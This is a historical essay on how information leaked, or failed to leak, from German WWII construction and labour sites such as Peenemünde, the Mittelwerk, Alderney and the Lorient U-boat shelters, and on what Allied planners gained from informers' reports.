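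One of his earliest successes began in January 1941, when an Alsatian named Gaessler asked the Germans in Nantes for permits to live and work there. The Germans became suspicious, and under questioning he admitted that he was a radio operator whom the Free French had sent from London with a naval officer, Count Honoré d'Estienne d'Orves. Gaessler agreed to change sides. The Germans arrested d'Estienne d'Orves and the people around him, moved the radio to Angers and kept sending messages, some containing false military information that the General Staff had approved. London was so pleased with the reports that it promoted both men. It also unwittingly told the Germans when the next operator would arrive by fishing boat, and the German navy was waiting for him.

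Dernbach's service also fed the Allies false information about coastal defences. One of his double agents, known as Bubi, was a watchmaker who smuggled watches from Switzerland into France. Swiss intelligence allowed the smuggling in return for reports on the German army, and Dernbach let it continue in return for reports on the Swiss. When Bubi's Swiss employer, a Lieutenant Richard, sent him to find out how heavily the Germans had fortified the west coast of France, the German high command in the West and the navy prepared a misleading answer. At Dernbach's request, Bubi then insisted on meeting the man Richard was really working for. Richard took him to a British intelligence officer at the consulate in Berne, who gave him further missions.

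Towards the end of 1942 another double agent betrayed Bubi, who did not return from a trip to Switzerland. Once the British knew Bubi was a double agent, they could discard his reports or search them for signs of what the Germans wanted to hide. It is unclear whether anyone in London had believed his account of the coast before then.

Dernbach also knew when a secret was not worth protecting. Froment's network asked Albert, one of Dernbach's double agents, to report on the troop trains that passed through Le Mans. French railwaymen serviced those trains, so anybody who wanted the information could get it from them. Albert's German controllers let him report everything he saw, since this strengthened his position in the network and did them little harm. Much the same reasoning could have applied to trains carrying cement.

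### What the Germans changed after a leak

Two German complaints about leaks are particularly well documented. The court complained about Henri Brunet's workshop, and General Heinemann complained about French builders at the ski sites. In both cases the Germans eventually removed French people from one part of the work instead of watching them more closely. They could do so because a printing machine in Caen and German units at the modified sites could take over that work. They were slow to act against Brunet, though, probably because his workshop was too convenient to give up over a suspicion.

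Machines could not replace the thousands of carpenters and steel fixers on the sites. Soviet and camp prisoners had less chance of talking to outsiders, but the Germans had to feed and house them, and under the convoy rule an untrustworthy prisoner needed twice as much guarding as an ordinary worker. Few of these prisoners had worked on a large concrete structure before. Local tradesmen already had the skills and lived at home. The OT could confine workers to closed camps, but that required more huts, food and guards.

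The Germans also chose labour over secrecy when they exempted OT workers from removal to Germany, which attracted draft dodgers. Stricter vetting would have kept many of them out, but the OT would then have had to find workers elsewhere.

Slower construction was a security risk because it gave informers more time. Suppose that a bunker takes 20 weeks to build and that there is a 5 per cent chance each week that someone reports it to London. The Germans then have a 36 per cent chance of finishing it unreported, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. If stricter controls halve the weekly risk but stretch the work to 30 weeks, their chance rises to only 47 per cent. If the controls cause the same delay but reduce the weekly risk only to 3.5 per cent, their chance falls to 34 per cent, which is worse than without the controls.

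These figures are invented, but the calculation helps explain why an officer might sensibly have preferred speed. He also had a more personal reason, since his superiors could count the bunkers he had finished but would rarely hear about a leak he had prevented.

### The leaks that failed

Later readers, like the officer's superiors, can't easily see the leaks that German security prevented. A worker whose drawing reached London might appear in a network's files, receive a medal or talk to an author after the war, but nobody would know about a worker who burned his drawing because a guard looked at him oddly. The surviving stories could therefore make German security look much worse than it was.

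If successes were more likely than failures to leave a record, historians could greatly overestimate how often attempts to send information from building sites succeeded. If 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, and half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures left a record, historians would find 15 successes and 7 failures. They would conclude that 68 per cent of attempts succeeded, rather than 30 per cent.

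Dernbach's interrogation partly corrects the bias, because it records German successes. He described the arrest of 45 to 50 people in the Paris network, 18 at Quimper in February 1942, about 15 in Froment's network, half of whom the Germans later released, and 12 in Bubi's case. That makes at least 90 people in four operations. But he seldom explained what they had been reporting, so we can't tell how many had sources on building sites. Some had also been sending information for months before the Germans caught them, so their arrests could only prevent further leaks.

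He also had reasons to emphasise his successes. He was a prisoner describing his career to fellow professionals on the winning side, and he knew more about the networks he had broken than about those he had missed.

A fairer test of German secrecy would start with the building sites instead of the informers. For every site in a region, historians could ask what the Allies knew, from any source, while the Germans were still working on it. The ski sites come close to such a test. The Allies eventually found all 96, so German security failed to hide them, however many informers it stopped. But the Allies searched exceptionally hard for launching sites, and the Germans may have hidden ordinary strongpoints in Brittany much better. Without a complete German inventory, the same test would be harder to carry out for those strongpoints.

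## Sites where workers were confined

Guards and passes could do little to stop workers who went home in the evening from talking about a site. In some places the Germans confined almost the whole workforce behind wire, inside a mountain or on an island. They did this mainly to get labour, but some also expected it to protect secrets. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, an engineer preparing to mass-produce the V-2 rocket, visited an aircraft factory north of Berlin where 4,000 prisoners lived behind electric fences. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare quotes his memorandum about the visit, in which he listed "greater protection for secrecy" as an advantage of using prisoners.

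### Peenemünde

Peenemünde lies at the northern end of Usedom, a Baltic island where the German army developed the V-2 and the air force tested the V-1. At first the Germans kept the number of foreigners there low for fear of leaks. In the spring of 1941 there were about 600 Poles, 1,000 contracted Italians and 100 French workers. Mass production needed many more people, and in June 1943 the first concentration camp prisoners arrived from Buchenwald with sixty SS guards. On 7 July Hitler insisted that, for security, no foreigners should work on the project. About a month later General Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket programme, ordered all assembly plants to use prisoners as a basic principle, although most prisoners were bound to be foreign.

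Jikeli (2014) writes in *Raketen und Zwangsarbeit in Peenemünde* that some of the thousands who worked at Peenemünde came out of conviction or to earn a living, but most were forced to come. *Peenemünde*, an article on Porta Polonica, an online portal about the history of Poles in Germany, gives the total number of forced labourers as 10,000 to 12,000, mostly Poles and Russians.

Some outside news reached the camps. Some Polish and Dutch workers met Carl Lampert, an Austrian priest, and Johannes ter Morsche, a Dutch communist who lived in the nearby resort of Zinnowitz. The two men gave them war news from forbidden radio stations. Somebody denounced the group. The Germans accused its members of high treason in October 1943 and sentenced many of them to death. If news could get into the camps, messages could presumably get out, but workers took an enormous risk even by listening to the news.

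Porta Polonica describes three sources who told the Home Army, the main Polish resistance force, about Peenemünde. Around the beginning of 1943, Antoni Kocjan, the Home Army's head of air intelligence, received information from a Pole whom the Germans had taken to Königsberg as a forced labourer. The man had heard of experiments with new weapons on an island near Stettin and thought the Germans meant to destroy London with them. He probably learned this because launching crews trained at Königsberg.

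The Home Army then sent an engineer, Jan Szreder, to Usedom as a voluntary worker. He got a job through a German employment office as a driver in Swinemünde, delivering food to the military centre. He never got into the closed area, but he found out about the camps and overheard Germans talking about "air torpedoes" that resembled small aircraft and took off from special launching pads.

The third source was Roman Träger, a German soldier stationed near the test site. His father, Augustin, an Austrian living in Bydgoszcz, was already helping the Polish resistance and persuaded him to do the same.

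Only the first of these men was a forced labourer, and he did not work at Peenemünde. Szreder was a planted agent who could move about because he was a driver. Träger wore a German uniform, so the fences were there to protect the secrets he knew rather than to confine him.

### What survives on paper

The stories of Szreder and the man at Königsberg rest largely on a 1970 book by Michał Wojewódzki, who collected testimony from people involved. Porta Polonica is not always up to date. It describes the Oslo Report, a 1939 warning about German weapons, as anonymous, although R. V. Jones revealed fifty years later that the German physicist Hans Ferdinand Mayer wrote it.

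Few wartime documents survive. Most of the Home Army's intelligence files burned in the Warsaw rising of 1944. Former members destroyed many of the rest after the war because the Communist government treated their service as almost a crime. British representatives told a joint historical commission that the Polish files in London no longer existed. The Polish historian Rafał Wnuk therefore looked for copies in American archives and described what he found in a 2002 newspaper article, which Weapons and Warfare has republished.

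The earliest report Wnuk found is dated 2 December 1942. It probably came from a worker at the Witkowice steelworks in the Czech lands, who had noticed secret work on very large hollow steel cylinders that were then sent to the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall-Borsig in Berlin. Wnuk considers this the first technical report on the V-2 rocket to reach the Allies. This is doubtful because the V-2 had a skin of thin sheet steel over a frame, and Rheinmetall-Borsig was best known for guns. The cylinders may have been for another weapon. Either way, the report came from a supplier's factory several hundred kilometres from Usedom.

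Other reports, from the summer of 1943, give their origin only as "Source Z". One described rockets with a range of 200 kilometres that the Germans were firing along the coast towards Gdynia and hoped to mass-produce in September or October. Another gave the exact position of the research centre, but dates from just after the British bombed the centre.

Wnuk thinks that Z often stood for Polish intelligence. His best evidence is that some of the Z reports are almost identical to Polish documents dated 28 June 1943. The phrase "Program A-4" in an American summary is weaker evidence. Wnuk argues that it must be Polish because English speakers would not call a project a program, but Americans do. Some of the Z reports are therefore probably Polish in origin, and it is reasonable to guess that the others are too.

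On 29 June a British cabinet committee decided to bomb Peenemünde. Polish reports written the day before can hardly have influenced that decision, but earlier ones may have. Microfilms that two Home Army veterans preserved include reports from early 1943 on the building of rocket engines, and a surviving register of courier messages suggests that these reports reached London.

None of the papers that Wnuk describes identifies a labourer in the Peenemünde camps as its source. The evidence is better for Luxembourgers. Jones wrote in his memoirs that reports reached London in June 1943 from Luxembourgers whom the Germans had conscripted to work at Peenemünde. If he was right, at least a few confined workers did get information out, and Wnuk was wrong to think that the Home Army had the only known network with agents inside.

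Confining every builder on the island would not have kept the rockets secret, because other workers could see them in flight. Henryk Skoczylas, a Pole who worked for a German farmer near Zinnowitz, had often seen what he called strange small aircraft shooting into the sky.

### The raid on Peenemünde

Nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943. Visibility was poor, and many bombs fell by mistake on the labour camp at Trassenheide. According to Porta Polonica, the raid killed 735 people, including 178 German staff. Weapons and Warfare puts the foreign dead at about 500. The two accounts are compatible if the other 50 or so dead were mostly German soldiers and families.

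About 3,000 foreign workers were living in the barracks, and roughly one in six of them died, compared with about one in forty of the other 9,000 or so workers at Peenemünde. Jones wrote that the British never had another report from the labourers who had risked so much to inform them. A better map of the camps might not have saved anyone, because the crews were not aiming at Trassenheide.

A week later Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, visited Hitler and apparently persuaded him that spies had led to the raid. Hitler gave the SS a share in managing rocket production, which was to move underground and use camp prisoners.

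### Mittelwerk

The new factory, the Mittelwerk, was in a pair of tunnels near Nordhausen in the Harz mountains. Prisoners from Buchenwald arrived on 28 August 1943 to extend them. Neufeld's *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* describes them sleeping in side tunnels full of dust while the blasting continued day and night. By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 sick or dying men to other camps, where they died too. The survivors moved to barracks outside the mountain in the spring of 1944.

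The camp, called Dora, became the centre of a larger system, Mittelbau. The SS sent about 60,000 people into this system, and between 20,000 and 25,000 of them died. These figures include several camps whose prisoners dug other tunnels nearby and never worked on rockets. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2 programme at the Mittelwerk.

Some of the prisoners would have made excellent informants. French and Belgian resistance fighters did most of the semi-skilled work on the rockets. They handled parts that hardly any construction worker in France saw, and many must have known what details an intelligence network wanted.

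Prisoners at Dora had very few ways to send information out. The transports of sick men went only to other camps. A prisoner could have tried to approach a German civilian in the factory, but he would have had to trust a stranger with his life, and the SS hanged prisoners it accused of sabotage, whether guilty or not. From 1944 an aircraft engine factory occupied the northern half of the tunnels. Its foreign workers did not belong to Dora and lived in separate barracks, but Neufeld describes such workers as effectively imprisoned too.

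Neufeld writes about labour and deaths rather than intelligence, so his account doesn't establish whether prisoners' information reached the Allies, or what they learned from it, before American troops reached Nordhausen on 11 April 1945. Survivors' memoirs alone can't settle this, because they show what the prisoners knew rather than what the Allies had heard. An Allied report from before the liberation that named an escaped or transferred prisoner as its source would be much better evidence.

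The Allies also needed such a source less over time. In 1944 the Home Army recovered an unexploded V-2 that had crashed beside the river Bug, and from September the rockets were falling on London. A prisoner could still have told the Allies where the factory was and how many rockets it made, but bombers could do little to a factory under a mountain.

### Alderney

Alderney, the northernmost of the Channel Islands, covers eight square kilometres and lies about 12 kilometres off the Cotentin peninsula. Nearly all its inhabitants left for Britain in June 1940. Construction workers on Alderney therefore had almost no local people to talk to, and a large garrison watched the whole island.

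The UK government's *The Lord Pickles Alderney Expert Review* (2024) has the best figures. Its panel of historians and archaeologists counted at least 7,608 to 7,812 workers and prisoners, of about thirty nationalities, who passed through Alderney during the occupation. As many as 5,800 were there at once in the late summer and autumn of 1943. The panel estimates that between 641 and 1,027 of them died on the island, and at least 97 more on the way to or from it. It found no evidence for the tens of thousands of deaths that some newspapers have reported.

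The OT ran four main camps, named Norderney, Helgoland, Borkum and Sylt. In March 1943 the SS took over Sylt and brought in about 1,000 prisoners from Neuengamme, a concentration camp near Hamburg. The prisoners were mainly meant to replace OT workers who had died, but the Germans also hoped that using heavily guarded prisoners would make the construction work more secret.

Kukula (2023), in the memoir of a Polish prisoner at Sylt, puts the SS force there at 80 men. That is about one guard for every twelve prisoners, a ratio the OT's own guard force could seldom have matched on the mainland. Kukula writes that the surrounding sea also helped the guards.

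Isolation also made the workers' lives worse. About 300 of some 4,500 non-Jewish civilian workers died, most of them from the Soviet Union, and the panel knows of no OT site on the French mainland with such a high death rate. French civilians on the mainland often helped forced labourers, and their presence alone restrained the guards.

### Two men in a boat, and others by ship

One chapter of the review records that two men escaped from Alderney in April 1944, although the introduction calls escape impossible. They were Hansel Duquemin, who worked on the OT's farm, and Henry Ingrouille, a fisherman who presumably knew how to handle a boat in some of the most dangerous waters in the Channel. Both were from Guernsey, and neither was a camp prisoner.

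MI19, the British intelligence branch that questioned escapers, issued reports on Alderney on 12 and 17 April. The panel used the first for its estimate that about 2,800 eastern Europeans arrived in July and August 1942, so figures on the workforce evidently reached London. For information about Dutch workers, the panel also cites two MI19 reports that have higher report numbers and are therefore probably later. The Independent's *Channel Island people profited from Nazis*, written when the British government released the files, mentions that escapers described starvation in the Alderney camps when they were interrogated, so at least some of what happened there was known in London during the war.

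The information was not always accurate. Stephen Ward, also in The Independent, described a British intelligence report of 19 April 1944 that counted 22 Channel Islanders working on Alderney. A German list from February had 81. The British report also included two men on the Guernsey government's payroll, although Guernsey had withdrawn all its employees by November 1942. The British figure may have covered only one group of islanders, but if it was meant to cover all of them, it left out nearly three-quarters.

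Many more people left Alderney on German ships than in small boats. Workers from Guernsey came and went in 1941 and 1942, and at least one man from Jersey served a six-month term. They could describe the island when they got home, but Guernsey and Jersey were also occupied, so someone still had to carry the information across the Channel.

The Germans also shipped out workers who were too ill to be useful. About 500 Soviet workers left for France in early 1943. That summer Maximilian List, the commandant of Sylt, examined every sick prisoner before a transport to Neuengamme because he suspected that healthy men would join it to escape. At least 12 of the 150 he sent are thought to have escaped on the journey.

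Workers from the Alderney sites had their best opportunity to talk in January and March 1944, when the Germans sent 150 sick prisoners, many of them elderly French Jews, back to France. A Jewish welfare organisation arranged for them to go to a hospital and a home in Paris. They were still prisoners, but after months on Alderney they were now in a city with many resistance networks. In May the Germans moved the remaining Jewish workers, about 440 people, to camps around Boulogne, and a large number reportedly escaped on the way or afterwards. The panel set out to count workers and deaths, so it did not investigate what any of these people told the resistance.

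### Comparing the sites

The V-1 ski sites and modified sites in northern France add two more labour regimes to the comparison.

| Place | Who worked there | Contact with outsiders | Known reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski sites | French firms and workers, alongside Germans | Daily | Descriptions and copied drawings in 1943 |
| Modified sites | German units, possibly with convicts | Little, though neighbours could watch | Vague reports from February 1944 |
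| Peenemünde | German staff, foreign workers, camp prisoners | Limited for workers; soldiers and drivers had more | Several by mid-1943, few of them traceable to a labourer |
| Mittelwerk | Camp prisoners, German civilians, and foreign workers in the northern half | Almost none for prisoners | Reports from prisoners: an open question |
| Alderney | OT workers, camp prisoners, some Channel Islanders | Almost none on the island, more in transit | MI19 interrogations in 1944 |

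The ski sites, where workers had the most contact with outsiders, produced the most detailed reports. This is what we would expect if confinement kept information from getting out, but five cases are weak evidence. Even if the labour regime made no difference, the most open of the five sites would have a one in five chance of producing the most detailed reports.

The ski sites stood among French villages and railway stations, and Michel Hollard could carry a report from there to Switzerland. Usedom was in Germany, where a Polish or French worker could not count on help from the local population. The ski sites were also built before the modified sites, at a time when a good description was more useful.

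Allied interest in these sites also varied. The British were searching hard for launching sites, but the Allies never tried to land on Alderney, and its garrison surrendered only in May 1945, so a worker's description of a bunker there had little practical use. The Allies could also see a good deal from the air. Aerial photographs from October 1943, March 1944 and June 1944 show the Germans building a fire-control bunker for the guns at Fort Albert, on the north coast.

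The SS construction brigades allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because they used the same kind of prisoner in different places. The brigade on Alderney had no civilians around it. Another brigade, with about 2,500 prisoners, built positions for the German air force in Normandy between March and August 1944. French civilians there gave the prisoners food and helped some to escape. Some of these positions may have been V-1 launching sites, since the air force operated that weapon.

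In late June 1944 the SS shipped the Alderney brigade's last 636 prisoners from the island to Saint-Malo and sent them across France by train. Over the following month 27 escaped. The SS shot 29 others, 18 of them on a single day, when guards fired into a wagon that four men were trying to escape from. The rest worked for several weeks on V-1 sites at Kortemark in Belgium. This supports the claim that the Germans used prisoners on such sites, though only after the V-1 attacks had begun.

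Leaving the island gave these men their first chance to escape, but the place they knew best was one the Allies had already decided to leave alone.

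## What the information changed, and what it cost

A report was useful if it led someone to a better decision than he would have made without it, and the more it improved the outcome, the more useful it was. Even an accurate description of Alderney's bunkers would not have been useful, because no landing was planned there.

A report that misidentified a weapon could still be useful if it placed the weapon in the right valley. Even a perfect drawing did not help a planner who already had a copy or had no bomb that could damage the building. The U-boat shelters on France's Atlantic coast are the strongest evidence that good intelligence did not always make a difference. The Allies knew about them while the Germans were still building them, but never destroyed one.

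### Jacques Stosskopf at Lorient

The Germans reached Lorient, a naval port in southern Brittany, on 21 June 1940, and a U-boat took on supplies there on 7 July. Admiral Karl Doenitz, who commanded the U-boats, moved his headquarters to the edge of the port in November. The French naval dockyard stayed open under French managers. Admiral François Darlan, the head of the French navy, had ordered this because he thought the Germans would simply use force if the French refused. Jacques Stosskopf, a 41-year-old naval engineer of Alsatian descent, ran the section that built new ships. He was fluent in German but at first avoided speaking it with the Germans.

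The fullest account of what Stosskopf did next is *En souvenir du Réseau Alliance* (2017), the bulletin of Association L'Alliance, which commemorates Alliance, a large French network that worked with British intelligence. The portrait is admiring because it relies partly on a book by his children, but it also quotes engineers who worked for him. From January 1941 naval engineers held monthly meetings at Vichy, where Stosskopf met Commander Trautmann of French naval intelligence. Trautmann's office was secretly passing information to the Allies through the American and Canadian missions, and Stosskopf agreed to help. Back in Lorient, he began posing as a willing collaborator so that he could walk around the dockyard without arousing suspicion.

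The Germans hid the U-boats' numbers, but each boat had an emblem, such as a sawfish for U-96 or a seahorse for U-97. Returning commanders flew a pennant for every ship they had sunk, white for a cargo ship and red for a warship. When a boat sent a part to the workshops for repair, the boat's number came with it. Stosskopf identified each boat and its commander by comparing German order forms with the emblems.

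From April 1941 Stosskopf's secretary and five engineers helped him. The engineers took turns walking round the berths and filling in a duplicated sheet that covered half a day and had a box for each mooring. They left the sheet in a drawer, and Stosskopf copied the results onto a large chart. Henry Giraud, one of the engineers, recalled that it never occurred to him to ask what the information was for. A crane driver who removed periscopes and an anti-Nazi German engineer also supplied details. Stosskopf memorised everything and recited it at Vichy.

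*The Bombing of Brittany* (Heathman 2010), a study from the US Army's staff college, puts the workforce on the first big shelter at Lorient at more than 15,000. The informants whose names survive were dockyard staff rather than builders. Stosskopf could use his German contacts to visit the shelters the OT was building on the Keroman peninsula. In November 1941 he sent a young engineer, who found the first two blocks finished and five U-boats under repair. Giraud remembered that most of the boats then moved to Keroman, where the guards were much more watchful. The shelters therefore hid the U-boats from the dockyard's informants as well as protecting them from bombs.

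Stosskopf carried documents to Vichy only once or twice. They included early designs for the shelters, which French army intelligence passed to two officers at the American embassy. Work at Keroman started in February 1941 and Trautmann recruited Stosskopf that year, so the designs probably reached the Americans after construction had begun.

Reports passed on at a monthly meeting were too slow to warn a convoy. If Stosskopf noted a U-boat's sailing just after one meeting, the news was a month old by the next, and the boat might already be on its way home. Other information stayed useful longer, such as his reports of damage, of new equipment for warm seas, and that a damaged boat had reached Lorient when the Allies thought their depth charges had sunk it.

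When the Germans occupied southern France in November 1942, Stosskopf could no longer send his reports through Vichy. Association L'Alliance thinks he made contact with the Alliance network that December, although Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Jacques Stosskopf* (2016) dates his recorded membership only from 1 May 1943. His reports now went to Maurice Gillet, a shipbroker in Brest. René Premel, a labourer in the Brest dockyard, sent the urgent ones by radio, and papers went to England by boat or aircraft.

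News from the ports was especially valuable from February to December 1942, when British codebreakers could not read the main cipher of the Atlantic U-boats. By the time Stosskopf had the faster route, a radio link, the British were reading the cipher again, with interruptions, and could often learn of a sailing from the Germans' own signals.

### The chance to bomb unfinished roofs

The table gives approximate building dates from Heathman and Association L'Alliance.

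| Shelter | Work began | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| Brest | January 1941 | Summer 1942 |
| Lorient, Keroman I | February 1941 | August 1941 |
| Lorient, Keroman II | About May 1941 | December 1941 |
| Lorient, Keroman III | October 1941 | January 1943 |
| St Nazaire | March 1941 | First pens July 1941, all 14 by June 1942 |

Until a shelter had its roof, ordinary bombs could wreck the shuttering, cranes and pumps. Heathman calls the failure to bomb the shelters at this stage perhaps the Allies' most critical missed opportunity in Brittany. Weapons and Warfare's *Evacuation of Brest, Lorient and St Nazaire* reprints a German naval account whose author wondered why the RAF had not tried to disrupt the work in 1941 and 1942, when German guns and fighters could not have stopped an attack. He thought continuous raids on the unprotected bases would have made the whole U-boat campaign ineffective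 by the end of 1942.

The British did not lack information about the U-boat bases. *U-Boats Blasted from Home Ports*, a newspaper story from Lisbon preserved by Papers Past, told New Zealanders in August 1941 about "giant shelters" of reinforced concrete, though it wrongly expected the U-boats' main base to be at Bordeaux. The RAF could also see the works from the air. Its photograph *Keroman in Lorient, showing U-Boat pens under construction* (1942), held by the National Archives, is dated 1 May 1942, when the largest block was still unfinished. The Air Ministry had already put Lorient, St Nazaire and Bordeaux on Bomber Command's list of targets in March 1941, at Churchill's insistence.

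According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the RAF made 33 night raids on Lorient in 1941 and dropped 396 tons of bombs, about 12 tons a raid. Most of the bombs fell on the town, and none of the raids was an attack on the area of the shelters.

Better aim would not have helped much with so few bombs. Suppose that the RAF had aimed all 396 tons at Keroman, that every bomb weighed 500 pounds, and that the bombs fell evenly within a mile of the target. That is about 1,584 bombs over 8.13 square kilometres. Keroman I and II together covered about 0.027 square kilometres, so the expected number of hits in the whole year is

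1,584 × 0.027 ÷ 8.13 ≈ 5.

In August 1941 the Butt Report, a British analysis of photographs taken during night raids, found that only two in three crews who claimed to have attacked French ports had come within five miles of their targets.

A much bigger effort was possible. By Heathman's figures, about 1,800 aircraft dropped nearly 3,000 tons of bombs on Brest between June 1941 and February 1942, aiming at the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* while the OT was building a shelter in the same harbour. On the same assumptions, 3,000 tons aimed at Keroman would have scored about 40 hits. That might have delayed the work by weeks or months, although a workforce of 15,000 could have repaired a good deal of damage.

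Heathman regards the raids on the warships as a failure because all three escaped to Germany in February 1942. Doenitz (1946) gives the British more credit in *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, an essay he wrote as a prisoner. He recalled that bomb hits at Brest had kept the ships from further operations in the Atlantic. Unlike the U-boats, the ships could not shelter under concrete. The choice of targets was therefore reasonable in 1941, even if the shelters turned out to matter more.

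Bomber Command also had few aircraft to spare from its attacks on Germany. In November 1941 it lost 37 of nearly 400 aircraft in one night. Heathman writes that Churchill then suspended all bombing until the spring, but Heathman's own figures show raids on Brest continuing into February, so it is more accurate to say that Churchill cut bombing back. By the spring the Germans had finished Keroman I and II and were using some of the pens at St Nazaire. Even a complete set of drawings sent to London by a builder in 1941 would probably not have changed any of this.

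### Bombing the finished shelters

American heavy bombers began attacking the bases in October 1942. Their commanders already thought it practically impossible for any available bomb to go through a dozen or more feet of reinforced concrete. They planned to hit the workshops, power supply and docks around the shelters to slow U-boat repairs.

This plan depended less on the thickness of the roof than on what was underneath it. If most of the repair work went on inside, destroying the buildings outside would achieve little. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that planners thought it very probable that the Germans had put much of the servicing under concrete. The planners went ahead anyway. After his capture in 1945, Doenitz told Allied officers that the shelters had held virtually all the necessary repair facilities and that bombing the surroundings had not seriously delayed the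 boats. A fitter who worked inside could have told the Allies about the repair facilities in 1942, but he would have been confirming what the planners already suspected.

The first raid, on 21 October, led to an accurate report that changed very little. Because of the weather, only 15 of the 90 bombers sent to Lorient attacked. They dropped 30 one-ton bombs, and observers on the ground reported that five had hit the central block of shelters. A French informant reported that none had penetrated more than five feet. The roof of Keroman I was more than ten feet thick. Ten days later General Carl Spaatz, the American commander, wrote that the shelters were "hard, maybe impossible nuts to crack", but he had expected as much in September, and the campaign went on until the following June.

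Reports of damage could also go out of date quickly. American bombers attacked St Nazaire five times between 9 and 23 November 1942, and a German naval prisoner said that afterwards work continued only inside the shelters. By 6 December, 13 days after the last raid, British observers thought the port was in full operation again. The next attack, by 66 aircraft, came on 3 January. According to a report from the ground, the Penhoët shipyard was then completely out of action, at least for the time being. Planners had good reason to want a second report within a fortnight, since the port had apparently recovered that quickly after the November raids.

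The American air force calculated that closing all five bases would take 250 sorties against each one every week for eight weeks, or 10,000 sorties in all. That meant about 19 raids a week the size of the one on 3 January, the air force's largest so far.

In January 1943 the British War Cabinet approved the bombing of whole towns around the bases. Heathman writes that bombers flew more than 2,000 sorties against Lorient in January and February. The wartime raids destroyed about 3,500 of the town's 5,000 buildings, and some 40,000 of its 50,000 inhabitants left. The shelters kept working, but the raids made Stosskopf's job harder because they reduced the old dockyard to little more than an annexe of the German base. In September he had to move to Quimper, about 60 kilometres away.

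The RAF first attacked the shelters with a bomb that could break through a roof, the 12,000-pound Tallboy, in August 1944. It scored nine direct hits at Brest between 5 and 13 August. The German account in Weapons and Warfare describes three partial breaches in a roof 5.6 metres thick, one of them ten metres across, but no damage to the U-boats. Rickard (2022), in *Bomb damage to U-boat Pens at Brest*, also describes damage largely limited to the roof. An exact report of the roof's thickness would at last have helped in choosing a weapon, but American troops were already in Brittany and the Germans were sending their U-boats away.

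### Reports on the invasion coast

Planners could do far more with information about the Normandy beaches, because they could change where troops landed, what the navy shelled and which batteries needed a special attack. They also had many sources besides workers. Military History Now's *The Hidden Normandy Campaign* (2019) describes a four-year effort by codebreakers, reconnaissance pilots, commandos and diplomats that involved about 18,000 encrypted German messages. Aspects of History's *D-Day and Intelligence* reports that German prisoners in three British interrogation centres gave information on the Normandy defences and the bunkers of the Atlantic Wall.

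Even a report from a Frenchman on the coast might not have come from a builder. CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie, describes gendarmes whose uniforms and passes helped them reconnoitre the Atlantic Wall in Calvados and Seine-Maritime. Allied staffs combined all these sources on the same maps and took care to hide their agents' identities. Historians can therefore seldom trace a symbol on an invasion map to a particular carpenter or draughtsman, and it is easier to establish what workers could add to the photographs than what they actually added.

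Workers could certainly help the Allies learn how thick walls were. On a photograph at 1:18,000, the scale the Allies used to search for V-1 sites, a wall two metres thick is about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and a finished roof hid the interior. The averages in the American handbook of 1943 presumably came from measured walls or from drawings, but commandos or captured papers could have supplied the figures as well as workers.

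Once analysts had a drawing of a standard bunker type, they could usually locate each example and track its construction faster from photographs than from couriers' reports.

For minefields, reports from people on the ground were more useful than photographs. A photograph might show a fence and disturbed soil, but a dummy minefield could look the same. A labourer who had to keep to a marked path on his way to work, or a farmer who knew where cattle still grazed safely, could help distinguish real minefields from dummies. Their information was good only until the Germans laid more mines.

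Guns caused the most trouble for intelligence, because they often arrived after the builders had left. At the Merville battery, east of the river Orne, British intelligence judged from the fortifications that the Germans had guns of about 150 millimetres. The 150 paratroopers who stormed the battery early on D-Day found 100-millimetre guns. About half of the men were killed or wounded. The planners might have ordered the attack even if they had known the true calibre, because the smaller guns could still have fired on the nearest landing beach.

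### The empty gun positions at Pointe du Hoc

At Pointe du Hoc, a headland west of Omaha Beach, the Allies expected six 155-millimetre guns. About 225 American Rangers climbed the cliffs on D-Day and found the gun positions empty. The Germans had moved the guns after bombing. A patrol found five about a kilometre inland, with ammunition beside them, and disabled them.

According to one often repeated account, French sources reported before the landing that the guns had gone. The officer due to lead the climb heard this, protested that the attack was unnecessary and suicidal, and lost his command. If the account is right, the report was accurate but incomplete, since the guns were still close enough to be dangerous. The report did not change the plan, even though the older information about the headland was out of date.

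Planners might reasonably ignore such a report. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that the guns are in place. Attacking the battery would lose them 30 men. Leaving it alone would lose them 200 men on the beaches if the guns are there, and none if they are not. Without a report, they would expect to lose 0.6 × 200 = 120 men on average by leaving it alone, so they attack.

A perfectly reliable report would let them cancel the attack in the 40 per cent of cases where the position was empty. It would save 0.4 × 30 = 12 men on average. But suppose the source is right only 80 per cent of the time. When he reports that the guns have gone, the chance that they are still there is

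(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27 per cent.

If the planners left the battery alone, they would then lose about 55 men on average, which is still more than the 30 lost in an attack. They would attack whatever the source reported, so his report is worth nothing to them, although he is usually right. With these invented figures, he would have to be right about 90 per cent of the time to change the decision.

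The most serious gap in Allied intelligence at Omaha Beach concerned the German troops rather than the fortifications. The 352nd Infantry Division had moved up to the coast in March 1944, but most of the Americans who landed there expected weaker troops. A bunker plan from 1943 could have every measurement right and still be misleading about how hard the bunker would be to capture.

### The price for informers

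Stosskopf's cover turned people in Lorient against him long before the Germans arrested him. In 1942 the Germans demanded 498 dockyard workers for a shipyard at Wesermünde in northern Germany. He helped reduce the number to 246, of whom 207 were fit to go. None volunteered, so he signed the volunteers' forms for them, which entitled them to send money home and return after a year. On 24 October he travelled with them to Germany. Hundreds of people demonstrated at Lorient station, and some shouted for his death.

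The Germans began arresting members of Alliance in September 1943 and may have found Stosskopf's name on a list that one agent was carrying. A German naval officer told an interpreter that it was high time to replace Stosskopf, and the interpreter took this as a warning. Stosskopf replied that he could not leave, because his flight might endanger his agents. The SS security service arrested him on 21 February 1944.

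He had trained himself to memorize reports, but he also kept a large envelope of papers at home, which he had updated daily since the start of the occupation. His wife and one of his engineers burned it the day before the Germans searched the house. According to Association L'Alliance, the Germans never troubled any of his informants in the dockyard.

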